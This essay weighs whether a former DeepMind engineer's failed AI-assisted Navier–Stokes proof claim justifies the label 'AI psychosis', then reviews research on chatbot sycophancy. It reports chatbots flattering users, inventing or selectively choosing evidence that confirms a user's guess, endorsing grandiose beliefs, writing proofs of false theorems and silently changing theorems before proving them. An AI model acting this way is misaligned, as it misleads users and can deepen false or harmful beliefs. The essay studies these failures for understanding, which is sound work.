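Confirmatory prompting, or asking for a check while hoping for approval, might help explain how a false belief grows, but by itself it doesn't show that anyone is ill. People often do it with colleagues as well as chatbots, and most of them are well.

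Rejecting the judgement of one's peers is closer to what psychiatrists look for in a delusion, but Jones gives no example of Budden doing this. He reasonably argues from the mathematicians' doubts that Budden was probably not solving Navier–Stokes "in 3 or 4 days". To show the symptom, he would have needed to describe how Budden responded to those doubts.

Jones is also inconsistent about where psychosis begins. He says he knows about a dozen people who can't tell their own expertise from ChatGPT's and have an inflated sense of what they can do. He describes them as "perhaps not in full LLM induced psychosis", partly because they are no danger to their families. About a minute later, he says that someone who sides with the AI against nearly all their peers does have LLM-induced psychosis, even if they are no danger to themselves or anyone else. Budden would be merely overconfident under the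 first description, unless Jones left something out. The second might include him, but it would also include many stubborn people who have never used a chatbot for anything important.

Jones accepts that the condition has no official standing. He expects it to enter the American diagnostic manual eventually, and thinks businesses shouldn't wait for that.

### From "shaky" to a diagnosis

The claim became stronger as other versions of the talk appeared. In the summary that Learning Library placed above the transcript, "expert mathematicians" "diagnose" Budden with LLM-induced delusion. Jones had said only that they were convinced, and mathematicians are not qualified to diagnose anyone. The summary also misspells Budden's name as "Buden", one of the spellings in the transcript, so it was probably produced from the transcript alone. Someone who read only the summary would reasonably conclude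 that experts had examined the case and reached a medical finding.

The podcast version came out on 24 February 2026, according to Jones's episode listing. Its new title mentioned Budden's old job and said the same thing could happen to listeners. According to the description, the episode explains how his claim "reveals the specific symptoms of LLM psychosis"; the description also calls this a "psychiatric risk". The bet's deadline had passed almost two months earlier, but the description doesn't mention the outcome or include any new evidence about Budden.

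The video, the summary and the podcast description all express one person's opinion, though someone who came across them separately could easily take them for three people's. It is unclear how much of the later use of the label, in English or other languages, goes back to Jones.

### The advice

Most of the talk is advice, and much of it would be sensible whatever one thinks about Budden.

Jones first tells users to regularly ask the chatbot to be adversarial and look for what is wrong with an idea. This is the obvious remedy for confirmatory prompting, but it may not be enough in a long conversation that has already gone wrong, as Brooks found when he kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check.

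He then warns against mistaking the chatbot's apparent expertise for one's own. If ChatGPT proposes a better way to install solar panels, a user who knows nothing about solar power can't tell whether it is right, and the chatbot's assurance is weak evidence that it is. He makes the same argument about software. Chatbots can easily produce any amount of bad code, but it takes an engineer to build something that works at scale, so he doesn't expect "Betty" in human resources to build her company's personnel system by describing it to a chatbot. Budden's case is harder than Betty's because he was an experienced engineer whose expertise was in a different field from the mathematics of fluids, and someone in that position may find it difficult to see where their competence ends.

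The third piece of advice is to submit to "a jury of your peers". If nearly everyone who knows the subject thinks you are wrong, you are probably missing something. Jones wants leaders to be able to shut the laptop, talk to a colleague and make a decision without the AI. He follows this rule on the mathematics, which he leaves to people who know more, but by the same rule he should have left the question of psychosis to psychiatrists.

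This advice also fits overconfidence better than psychosis. Someone who is too sure of an idea can ask for objections and listen to colleagues, but these steps are much less likely to persuade someone with a delusion in the psychiatric sense, who would need a clinician more than advice on prompting.

Finally, Jones predicts that companies will start testing their leaders, probably every quarter, to make sure they aren't under "undue influence by AI". He doesn't say what the tests would measure, but he acknowledges that they still have to be written and says he will start thinking about how. A test of whether executives accept correction would be a test of judgement, and a company could learn much the same by having someone competent check their work.

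## Whether the public record supports the label

By definition, someone with a delusion sincerely holds a false belief that the people around them don't share, and keeps it despite contrary evidence. A psychiatrist who suspects a delusion asks how the person came to the belief and what would change their mind. Nobody has published such an interview with Budden, so anyone applying the definition has to rely on the material he made public, which is some code, prompts, a bet and a handful of posts.

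### Delusion

It isn't clear which of Budden's beliefs the commentators had in mind. Freeman, who opened the Lean forum thread, thought Budden was claiming to already have a Lean proof, which he did not have. Rute, who had followed the files more closely, thought he was promising to deliver one. A promise to finish within days is a forecast, and people often make reckless forecasts about deadlines without anyone doubting their sanity.

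Budden's $10,000 bet is the best sign that he was sincere, but a bet is a less reliable guide to belief than it looks. Suppose he stood to win or lose $10,000. If he cared only about the money, he should have bet only if he thought he had at least an even chance of winning. But if the publicity was worth $8,000 to his start-up, a 10 per cent chance was enough, and if it was worth $10,000, he could have bet with no hope of winning. Timothy Chow made a similar assumption when he suggested raising the stakes to a million dollars. He expected Budden to lose and pay, and to get publicity and help with Lean in exchange.

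Whether the belief was fixed is harder to judge, but the record is at least consistent with someone who can't accept criticism. Experts criticised the first files almost at once, and Budden carried on for at least two weeks. On 5 January, after the deadline had passed, he still meant to finish and blamed mathlib for the delay. Eric Wieser joked that Budden had evidently decided Lean made it "too hard to get away with writing nonsense". Rute doubted that anyone would help Budden with his software problems given his behaviour, and said that he had never been open about how he was using Lean.

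But Budden also took coaching from Elliot Glazer, and his next file compiled. According to Olšák, he presented its contents as basic results, a more modest description than a grand delusion would suggest. He then posted a screenshot of the errors he hadn't fixed, although people with delusions tend to explain contrary evidence away.

This evidence is limited because Budden accepted that his code was wrong but may never have accepted that the mathematics was missing. Someone who firmly believed in his proof, and thought of Lean as a clerical chore, would also fix errors and complain about the library. Competence does not rule out a delusion either, since the American diagnostic manual includes delusional disorder, in which a person can function fairly normally apart from the delusion and its consequences. The diagnosis also requires the delusion to last at least a month. Budden's posts, from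 the first files to the complaint about mathlib, cover 16 days, though he may have held the belief for longer.

The bet's deadline and outside judge also count in his favour, but less than they might seem to, because a person who is completely certain of passing a test has no reason to avoid it. How they respond to failing is more revealing. Allan Brooks gave up his theory when Gemini told him it was almost certainly wrong. The only known sign of Budden's reaction is his post of 5 January, in which he said he was trying to "finalise" the work. He didn't retract his claim there, but he did concede that the work was unfinished, and he didn't accuse the judges of cheating or say that he had secretly won.

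Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Budden's former employer, Google DeepMind, was also optimistic about AI and this problem. Google DeepMind (2025) had presented its own work on fluids as a new way to use AI on long-standing problems in mathematics. The description of another prediction market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, cites Hassabis as having said in January 2025 that a solution would come within a year to a year and a half. Traders there gave DeepMind's team a 22 per cent chance of publishing one by 2027. But in *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, traders put the chance of a valid proof from Budden at only 2 per cent.

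The public record therefore doesn't establish that Budden had a delusion, but it doesn't rule one out, mainly because it ends just when his response to failure would have been informative.

### Overvalued idea

If Budden believed what he said, "overvalued idea" fits him better than "AI psychosis". His confidence was far out of proportion to his evidence, yet he took some correction. But much the same is true of most people who have been badly wrong about something they cared about, and psychiatrists usually reserve the term for a belief that comes to dominate a person's life, often with some harm to their health, work or family.

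The headline of TechRadar's *Do you have 'AI psychosis'?* quotes a description of people who become "obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care". Nobody has reported such behavior by Budden. Vasan could look for signs of it in Brooks's transcript. In Budden's case, the closest thing is his remarks about writing all the code at the last minute, which is common when people have deadlines.

Both psychiatric terms also assume that he was sincere. If he never thought he was close to a proof, neither applies.

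### Publicity, crankery and overconfidence

Olšák reported a common belief that Budden was using bold claims to draw attention to his start-up. That would explain why he announced a result before he had it and why he released snippets instead of complete projects. It is a weaker explanation for the screenshot full of errors, and for why a founder would attach a date to a claim that was likely to embarrass his company within weeks. Perhaps he thought any attention was good. Olšák himself didn't treat the whole thing as a stunt. He said people should appreciate Budden's interest in Lean, but that his rhetoric was lowering his credibility. Founders often promote things they sincerely believe in, so the desire for publicity doesn't settle whether he believed the claim.

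Tomas Skrivan compared Budden to ordinary cranks, a comparison that requires no special theory about chatbots or start-ups. Mathematicians have always received hopeless proofs of famous conjectures from people who misjudge what a proof requires and take objections as obstruction. Budden did misjudge what a proof requires, but he let Glazer teach him, whereas cranks are notorious for refusing instruction. Skrivan was also giving a first impression, in the same post in which he asked who Budden was and several hours before he "got interested in this spectacle" and began reading the LeanDojo statement.

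Kevin Buzzard's point about DeepMind explains why people listened to Budden, but not why he made the claim. It also helps explain the label. If Budden had not worked at DeepMind, his broken Lean file would have been one of many, and Jones would not have had an example to alarm executives with.

Overconfidence about AI is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions. Nobody in the thread argued for it at length, although Rute's phrase "ambitious promises to deliver" and Matthew Coke's remark that people attempting something so large can mistime it both come close. By late 2025 chatbots were writing useful software quickly. A program that nearly works often needs only a few fixes, and an engineer used to this might well expect the same of a proof, where the missing step may be the entire problem. Budden's complaint that he was fighting mathlib and not the LLMs would make sense if he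 thought the hard part was done and only fixes remained.

Budden was wrong about what he could do with ChatGPT 5.2, but less wrong about AI in general. Less than nine months later, as Quanta Magazine reported, 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations, with a proof checked in Lean. That result doesn't validate his files, but it makes his hope that AI could solve the problem harder to cite as a symptom of "AI psychosis".

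Overconfidence and a founder's appetite for attention would be enough to explain everything Budden is known to have done, without psychosis. This doesn't prove that he was well, because a person can be overconfident and unwell at the same time.

The thread is also evidence against the claim that mathematicians had diagnosed him. Eighteen people, not all of them mathematicians, posted in it, and they mostly discussed noise, publicity, bad code and how to state the problem properly. None of them called him psychotic, but this is weak evidence of what they thought privately, since the forum was for Lean users and Buzzard objected even to a discussion of the bet's terms. Olšák's report of the common belief is better evidence because he was describing other people's opinion as well as his own.

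### What the chatbots added

People announced false solutions to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem long before chatbots. In 2006 Penny Smith, a mathematician at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, posted a proof that solutions stay smooth, then withdrew it within weeks because of a serious flaw. In January 2014 Mukhtarbay Otelbaev, a senior mathematician in Kazakhstan, also announced a proof of smoothness. His paper was long and in Russian, so volunteers began translating it while others tested the argument and found a counterexample to one of its more general theorems. Otelbaev soon admitted that an inequality he relied on was false, and people treated his failed proof as a mistake.

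Specialists took weeks to refute Otelbaev's paper, whereas Budden's first file failed as soon as anyone ran it. Part of the difference is training, since Otelbaev had spent a career on differential equations. The chatbot also matters, because someone without that training can now use one to produce pages of plausible equations about fluids in a weekend, which would once have been a struggle.

The amateur mathematician Victor Porton announced an AI-assisted solution at about the same time as Budden, and a company called Prothean Systems claimed to have solved the problem with its own system. The software engineer who blogs as aphyr pointed out that Prothean contradicted itself by claiming to have proved both that smooth solutions always exist and that particular starting conditions lead to blow-up. The company also offered an online demonstration as evidence, but one of its "solutions" shows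 all the fluid collapsing to a point, even though the equations describe a fluid that can't be compressed. From the code, aphyr found that the demonstration simulated separate particles that had no effect on one another, not a fluid.

The post puts Prothean among a "wave of LLM nonsense" without showing that a chatbot wrote the paper. Its author notes that we call it fraud when a company knowingly makes false claims, then asks what to call it when someone sincerely believes a chatbot's errors and passes them on. The question applies equally to Budden, and "psychosis" is one answer, though "mistake" would cover most cases.

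These claims are too few to show a trend. Still, if chatbots make it easy to write something that looks like a proof, there will be more false proofs, even if chatbots have no effect on anyone's mind. In the Learning Library transcript, Jones warns of people whose brains AI has "hijacked" and says that ChatGPT seems to have convinced Budden that he was close. But Budden could just as well have been convinced already and then had ChatGPT write up the result.

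Budden's complete chat logs would help considerably in judging whether the label fits. They would show whether the main idea was his or the model's, whether he became more confident after it praised him, and how it replied if he ever asked for objections. Their dates would also show whether he made the bet before or after the conversations that supposedly persuaded him. If he made it before, ChatGPT could have strengthened his confidence but not created it. Readers can't determine any of this from the prompts he chose to share.

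Researchers have obtained chat logs from people other than Budden. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that, in the chats researchers analyzed, chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones.

*You're Not Crazy* describes a medical professional, "Ms. A", who had worked with language models and understood them well. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o to help her find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. She pressed it to "unlock" more information and urged it to use "magical realism energy". These details let readers see how much she brought to the conversation and weigh her lack of sleep. The case also supports Jones on one point, since Ms. A's technical knowledge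 didn't protect her.

A person's history matters as much as the chats. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, described a 41-year-old man with psychotic symptoms related to his frequent use of AI at work, which is roughly what Jones fears for executives. But the man had already had psychosis brought on by drugs, including anabolic steroids and cannabis. Someone who knew only about his job and chatbot use would probably have blamed the chatbot too much. *The True Edge of AI Psychosis*, from the University of Kentucky, treats this kind of vulnerability as central and describes the rare serious cases as ones in which someone who is already struggling uses a warm and endlessly available technology. Budden's medical history isn't public, and he has no duty to publish it.

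One proposed mechanism fits Budden rather poorly. *Researchers Identify 3 Key Drivers Behind 'AI Psychosis'* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hypothesis from British and German researchers who compared cases in journals and the press. They think several chatbot features combine over prolonged use into an "amplification spiral", in which user and chatbot build up a delusion together. The spiral depends on the user lacking the reality checks that friends or professionals normally provide. Budden had many such checks. Strangers told him within hours that his code was bad, traders were betting on how he would fail, and Glazer was helping him in private. He may have ignored them on the point that mattered, but he wasn't alone with a chatbot, as Brooks largely had been.

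Someone could also give a fresh chatbot Budden's original prompts, along with a neutrally worded version of the same questions. If only the original wording produced reassurance, that would be good evidence that the prompts had shaped the answers. It would still not show what Budden would have done without a chatbot, and Otelbaev made his own Navier–Stokes claim without one.

### Diagnosing a stranger

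If Jones were a member of the American Psychiatric Association, he would have broken its Goldwater rule, which bars members from offering a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

The rule goes back to the 1964 US presidential election, when the magazine Fact asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he wasn't. Some added diagnoses, which conflicted with one another. Goldwater sued for libel and won, and the association adopted the rule in 1973.

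The Goldwater Rule, which bars psychiatrists from diagnosing public figures they haven't examined, doesn't bind a business commentator like Jones, but the reasons for it mostly apply to laymen too. People show only a small, selective part of their behaviour in public, particularly when they are promoting a company, and it leaves out most of what a psychiatrist would ask about. A false diagnosis can also do lasting harm. Budden runs a business, and anyone who considers investing in it or working for it may come across the word "psychosis" next to his name. Jones's opinion has less authority than a psychiatrist's and is no better informed, but the summary that had mathematicians "diagnose" Budden made it seem more authoritative than it was.

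Defenders of the label can reply that it is an everyday warning about a real danger, not a diagnosis, and that people who use chatbots at work can't wait for psychiatrists to agree on a name. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, gave a similar warning in 1976. *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, quotes him as writing that even short exposure to a simple program could induce "delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was using a clinical word loosely, but in hindsight he was right to worry.

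Weizenbaum, however, was describing a pattern, not attributing an illness to a named man. Jones could answer that people listen because of the name. An executive may ignore a general remark about normal people but pay attention to one about a former DeepMind director.

This defence works only while the term means something fairly definite. In October 2026 Elon Musk said he had experienced AI psychosis about six times in the past year. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He Has Had 'Cyber Psychosis' Half a Dozen Times* (2026), he connected it with his belief that AI can understand beauty and good taste. An executive can't learn much about what to avoid from a term that covers both this and patients in hospital. Belshaw, in *On 'AI psychosis'*, doubts that such pejorative terms help at all. He would rather compare heavy reliance on AI with addictions such as betting, and ask why it affects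 people so differently.

The label may also put off the people it is meant to protect. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* begins with a man who asked online for a second opinion on a programming project. A friend found that none of the code made sense or did anything, and asked for more context. The experts in the article recommend approaching such a person with careful compassion. Glazer's coaching, whatever his reasons, was closer to this than anything the commentators did, and it is the only outside intervention known to have changed what Budden posted.

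Jones could have given his warning without the diagnosis. Budden, a former DeepMind director, bet $10,000 on a proof that no checker had accepted and no specialist had read. That ought to worry an executive who relies on a chatbot, whatever Budden's state of mind was.

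## What studies found about chatbots and the confidence of skilled users

A chatbot's approval of a proof is evidence that the proof is correct only if the chatbot would have been less likely to approve a wrong one. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of that difference, which users rarely know. A user can therefore reason correctly from a chatbot's answers, become almost certain, and still be wrong.

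### Three approvals

Suppose a user thinks a proof has a 10 per cent chance of being right and shows it to a reliable checker, which approves 90 per cent of right proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Of 100 such proofs, 10 are right and 90 are wrong. The checker approves nine from each group, so one approval raises the chance that the proof is right to 50 per cent.

Several approvals are easier to combine using odds. The odds that the proof is correct start at 1 to 9. Each approval multiplies them by 9, the likelihood ratio, because the checker is nine times as likely to approve a correct proof as a wrong one. Three independent approvals bring the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent.

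A sycophantic checker also approves 90 per cent of right proofs, but it approves 80 per cent of wrong ones too, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.125. Three approvals from it justify a confidence of about 14 per cent, hardly more than the user started with. Because the user sees the same three approvals from either checker, they can mistake the second for the first, and all their reasoning after that error can still be logical.

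The same error makes later criticism easier to dismiss. Suppose the user, now 99 per cent sure, shows the proof to a reliable human expert, who rejects it. The rejection divides the odds by 9, leaving the user 90 per cent sure. A user who had correctly allowed for the AI's sycophancy would be less than 2 per cent sure. Jones treated siding with the AI against one's peers as a symptom of psychosis, but in this example one wrong assumption about the AI is enough to cause it.

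Three approvals from one model are also weaker evidence than approvals from three separate checkers. If the later answers only repeat the first, the chance that the proof is correct stays at 50 per cent, even when the checker is sound. Partial overlap also greatly weakens the evidence. If 5 per cent of wrong proofs contain a kind of mistake that the model never notices, it will approve those proofs every time, and no number of approvals can raise the chance above two in three.

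Some real models are worse than the sycophantic checker. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) tested a small open model on 200 true statements from research mathematics and 200 altered, false ones. The model called 38 per cent of the false statements false, but also 38.5 per cent of the true ones, so a user could learn nothing from a verdict of "false". It often ran out of space before reaching any verdict. This model is far weaker than the ones behind ChatGPT, and it was given only the statements, without proofs.

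### How a rational user goes wrong

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examined whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Both use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds above are also based on this rule.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a user with some initial evidence d₀ and several possible explanations for it. The user picks one explanation, h\*, with a probability that matches how likely it seems, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the real world. The sycophantic one replies with an example d₁ of what one would expect to see if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates in the usual way:

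p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

The formula is right, but the user has applied it to the wrong kind of evidence, because d₁ depends on the user's own guess. Batista and Griffiths show that if one averages over all the guesses and all the replies, the new probability of each explanation is exactly the old one:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Such users would learn nothing as a group, but each one who keeps receiving examples that fit one explanation becomes surer of it. If ten users each give a theory a 10 per cent chance, then on average one of them mentions it to the chatbot and becomes convinced of it, while the other nine become convinced of something else. All ten are now certain, but their average belief in the theory is still 10 per cent. People who have invented a theory are worse off because they will probably bring it up every time, and then even the average rises.

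Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated whole conversations. The question in each has two possible answers, and the user starts out undecided. A round goes like this:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the true answer with a probability of 3/5.
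3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so twelve more reports on one side than on the other are enough to raise her confidence in that side from 50 per cent to above 99.

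Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at some point became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. The other half became just as sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often.

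Making the chatbot truthful helped but did not solve the problem, because a chatbot that never lies can still present facts selectively. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a user who is worried about vaccines. One headline that day reports a study that found no link to autism, and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot would mention the allergic reaction.

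The simulations had no human participants, and the simulated user could consult only the chatbot, whereas Budden had plenty of critics. The two papers show that sycophancy alone could mislead a sensible person, which weakens any argument that someone is ill because they hold a false belief. But the simulations can't be used to estimate how often people are misled this way.

### Experiments with people

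Batista and Griffiths also tested their theory on 557 people recruited online. In a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another set of numbers.

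The chatbot's instructions varied. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, while one told to contradict it might show 2-8-14. A third showed random even numbers regardless of the guess, and a fourth had no special instructions about which numbers to choose.

| Numbers the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
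|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Numbers that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Numbers that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group the chatbot praised the participants' thinking, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule.

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm. Confidence rose by only five points out of 100 after a five-minute game, which is far from a delusion. The larger effect was on people whose confidence should have fallen. Most participants who were given random numbers soon learned that their guess was wrong, but the ordinary chatbot kept participants from finding this out. The participants weren't experts, but the puzzle needs no special knowledge, so mathematicians may not be immune.

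Other experiments looked at opinions and personal life, and barely addressed expertise in a task. According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. They thought the sycophantic answers were better than the others and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which gives companies a reason to keep chatbots sycophantic.

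*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 participants in all. Some read about a quarrel and an AI's response to it, while others spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Both studies randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up.

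The participants had no professional expertise in conflict, but those who discussed their own quarrels knew far more about the facts than the chatbot did. Its agreement still affected them, which is a small reason to doubt that knowledge alone protects people. However, nobody can check an opinion about a quarrel as they would a proof, so it is hard to say how much of the extra confidence was misplaced.

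### Conversations outside the laboratory

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It found that fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality. In some of these, Claude endorsed stories of persecution or grandiose claims about the user's spiritual identity, with emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED".

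The study covers several kinds of risk to users' independence, concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. It found less risk in technical conversations, but this is weak evidence about people like Budden. Software looking for distorted beliefs would have to detect that a proof is wrong before it could count the conversation, and a bad proof is much harder to detect than a claim to be a prophet. The study also doesn't identify which users were experts in what they were discussing, and it mostly measures a conversation's potential effects, because the researchers seldom saw what the user went on to believe.

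Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues judged risky. The share of rated conversations that were judged risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of delusional spirals. Such logs can show how a spiral develops, but not how many conversations on the same subjects end harmlessly.

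### False theorems

None of these studies asked anyone to judge a mathematical proof. Researchers have tested how readily models "prove" false statements, but those tests have no human participants. They measure how good a model is as a checker and don't measure its effect on the user's confidence.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a model rewrite problems from 2025 high-school mathematics competitions as plausible but false theorems. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and improved the wording, which left 504 problems. In one example, the original task was to prove that a certain kind of polynomial always has a root that isn't a real number, and the false version was to prove that it never does.

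Of the ten models, GPT-5 did best, producing a proof of the false theorem 29 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2 per cent. An AI judge sorted the responses and agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 250.

GPT-5 did worse on problems that required a full proof rather than just a final answer, accepting 38.9 per cent of those false theorems. The rate was 21.5 per cent when it could solve the original problem and 47.7 per cent when it couldn't. This is a concern for anyone working on an open problem, which a model is unlikely to be able to solve. However, competition problems are very different from research, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

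*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the research group behind *BrokenMath*, describes BrokenArXiv, a later test that uses research mathematics. The group took statements from the abstracts of new papers, altered 87 of them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. The same models were also tested on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

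| Model | Score on Olympiad proofs | Score on false research statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 could write nearly perfect Olympiad proofs but still failed on most of the false statements. Budden used ChatGPT 5.2, which was released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. If it was similar to them, getting a proof from it was poor evidence that a valid proof existed.

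Cheng and colleagues point out that a model could get full marks on a test made up entirely of false statements by calling everything false, without knowing any mathematics. That strategy doesn't explain GPT-5.5's score, because the model also answered 74 per cent of a separate set of research questions correctly.

The tests also don't fully cover Budden's situation, because someone working on an open problem usually asks for a proof of a statement that may well be true. A model could be very good at spotting false theorems and still write a worthless proof of a true one.

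### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

Budden's expertise was in AI, and he had no known record of work on the equations of fluids. Expertise in AI should help a user recognize that chatbots approve work too easily, and so avoid mistaking a sycophantic check for a sound one. A user who knows the relevant mathematics can check the proof without the chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues tried to model the first kind. Their simulated user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out during the conversation how often this one was being sycophantic. She did much better than the trusting user. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, she became certain of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Heavier sycophancy was less dangerous because she noticed it and discounted the replies.

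A flattering chatbot that could only tell the truth misled this warned user more effectively than one that lied, probably because carefully selected facts are harder to detect than made-up claims. An AI professional using a good modern chatbot may be in the same position, since the chatbot is right so often that there seems little reason to discount what it says.

Human evidence on this point is patchier, but it suggests that people who know a chatbot flatters its users don't always discount what it tells them. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks began to suspect his chatbot of flattering him but kept spiralling, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he lived in a false universe. They also cite several experiments in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

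Studies on teaching people about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons made students better at regulating their use of a chatbot in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 study by Aru and colleagues, in which a short course did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Lessons for students are also weak evidence about how a career at DeepMind affects someone's use of chatbots.

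People can also do better work with AI without getting better at judging that work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an article on this gap by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, titled *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that the gap may arise because people usually start checking their work when it feels difficult, and a fluent, instant answer removes that feeling, especially for novices.

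An experienced engineer who is new to fluid equations is a novice in this sense, and equations that ChatGPT has typeset neatly don't feel difficult.

Subject knowledge very likely gives a good deal of protection, but how much is harder to judge because none of these experiments gave specialists a problem from their own field. A specialist who reads the proof can check it fairly reliably, whatever the chatbot says about it. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that models' unsupported claims about proofs are particularly dangerous for non-experts doing research. But specialists make mistakes too, as Otelbaev did with his own Navier–Stokes proof, and a sycophantic chatbot would give them one more reason not to recheck their work.

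### Adversarial prompts

Jones advised users to ask the chatbot to be adversarial. Budden's prompts did the opposite, according to people who saw them. Petrov and colleagues tested a mild version of Jones's advice by telling models to check whether a statement was correct before trying to prove it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34 percentage points, moving from among the worst of the ten models to among the best, but the instruction didn't eliminate the problem.

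Much of the improvement came from cases where the model corrected the error in the theorem without flagging the change, then proved the corrected version. This is better than a false proof, but it could still mislead a user who doesn't compare the corrected theorem with the original, much as a misformalization in Lean could.

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, the chatbot told to contradict people's guesses came closest to adversarial prompting with human users. More than twice as many people found the rule with it as with the ordinary chatbot, and its users lost confidence in their guesses, which were mostly wrong. Random numbers worked even better. The contradicting chatbot's evidence still depended on the user's guess, and people seem to learn more from evidence unrelated to what they think.

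A model that rejects too many statements isn't very informative either. After Cheng and colleagues trained their small model to recognise false statements, it rejected 79 per cent of them, but also 51.5 per cent of the true ones. If a user gave a statement a 10 per cent chance of being true, this model's approval should raise that to roughly 20 per cent and its rejection should lower it to about 7 per cent. The training made the model only slightly useful, and one such rejection is a poor reason to abandon a good idea.

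### Fresh sessions and second opinions

Starting a new conversation is a popular remedy that seems to have helped Brooks, but it can't be enough by itself. The main results in *BrokenMath* come from fresh sessions, where the models received the false theorem in the first message, without any earlier flattery, and still tried to prove it.

A long conversation can make a model more likely to accept a false theorem. In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues asked a model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false theorem from their collection, and then asked it to prove "its own" result. This raised the rate at which models accepted false theorems by up to 15.6 percentage points. A user who develops a theory with a chatbot and then asks the same chatbot to check it creates a similar situation.

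Anthropic has also tested how well its models recover when they take over a conversation that an older Claude model handled badly. The model taking over reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. The test is part of the company's work on users' well-being, so the results may be different for mathematics, but they suggest that how much it helps to start a new conversation depends heavily on the model.

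The wording of the first message also matters. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a user said only "I believe the answer is X", where X was wrong, and models from seven families agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Opening a new session with "I have solved Navier–Stokes" may therefore lose much of the benefit of starting afresh, as Brooks's first, leading question to Gemini did.

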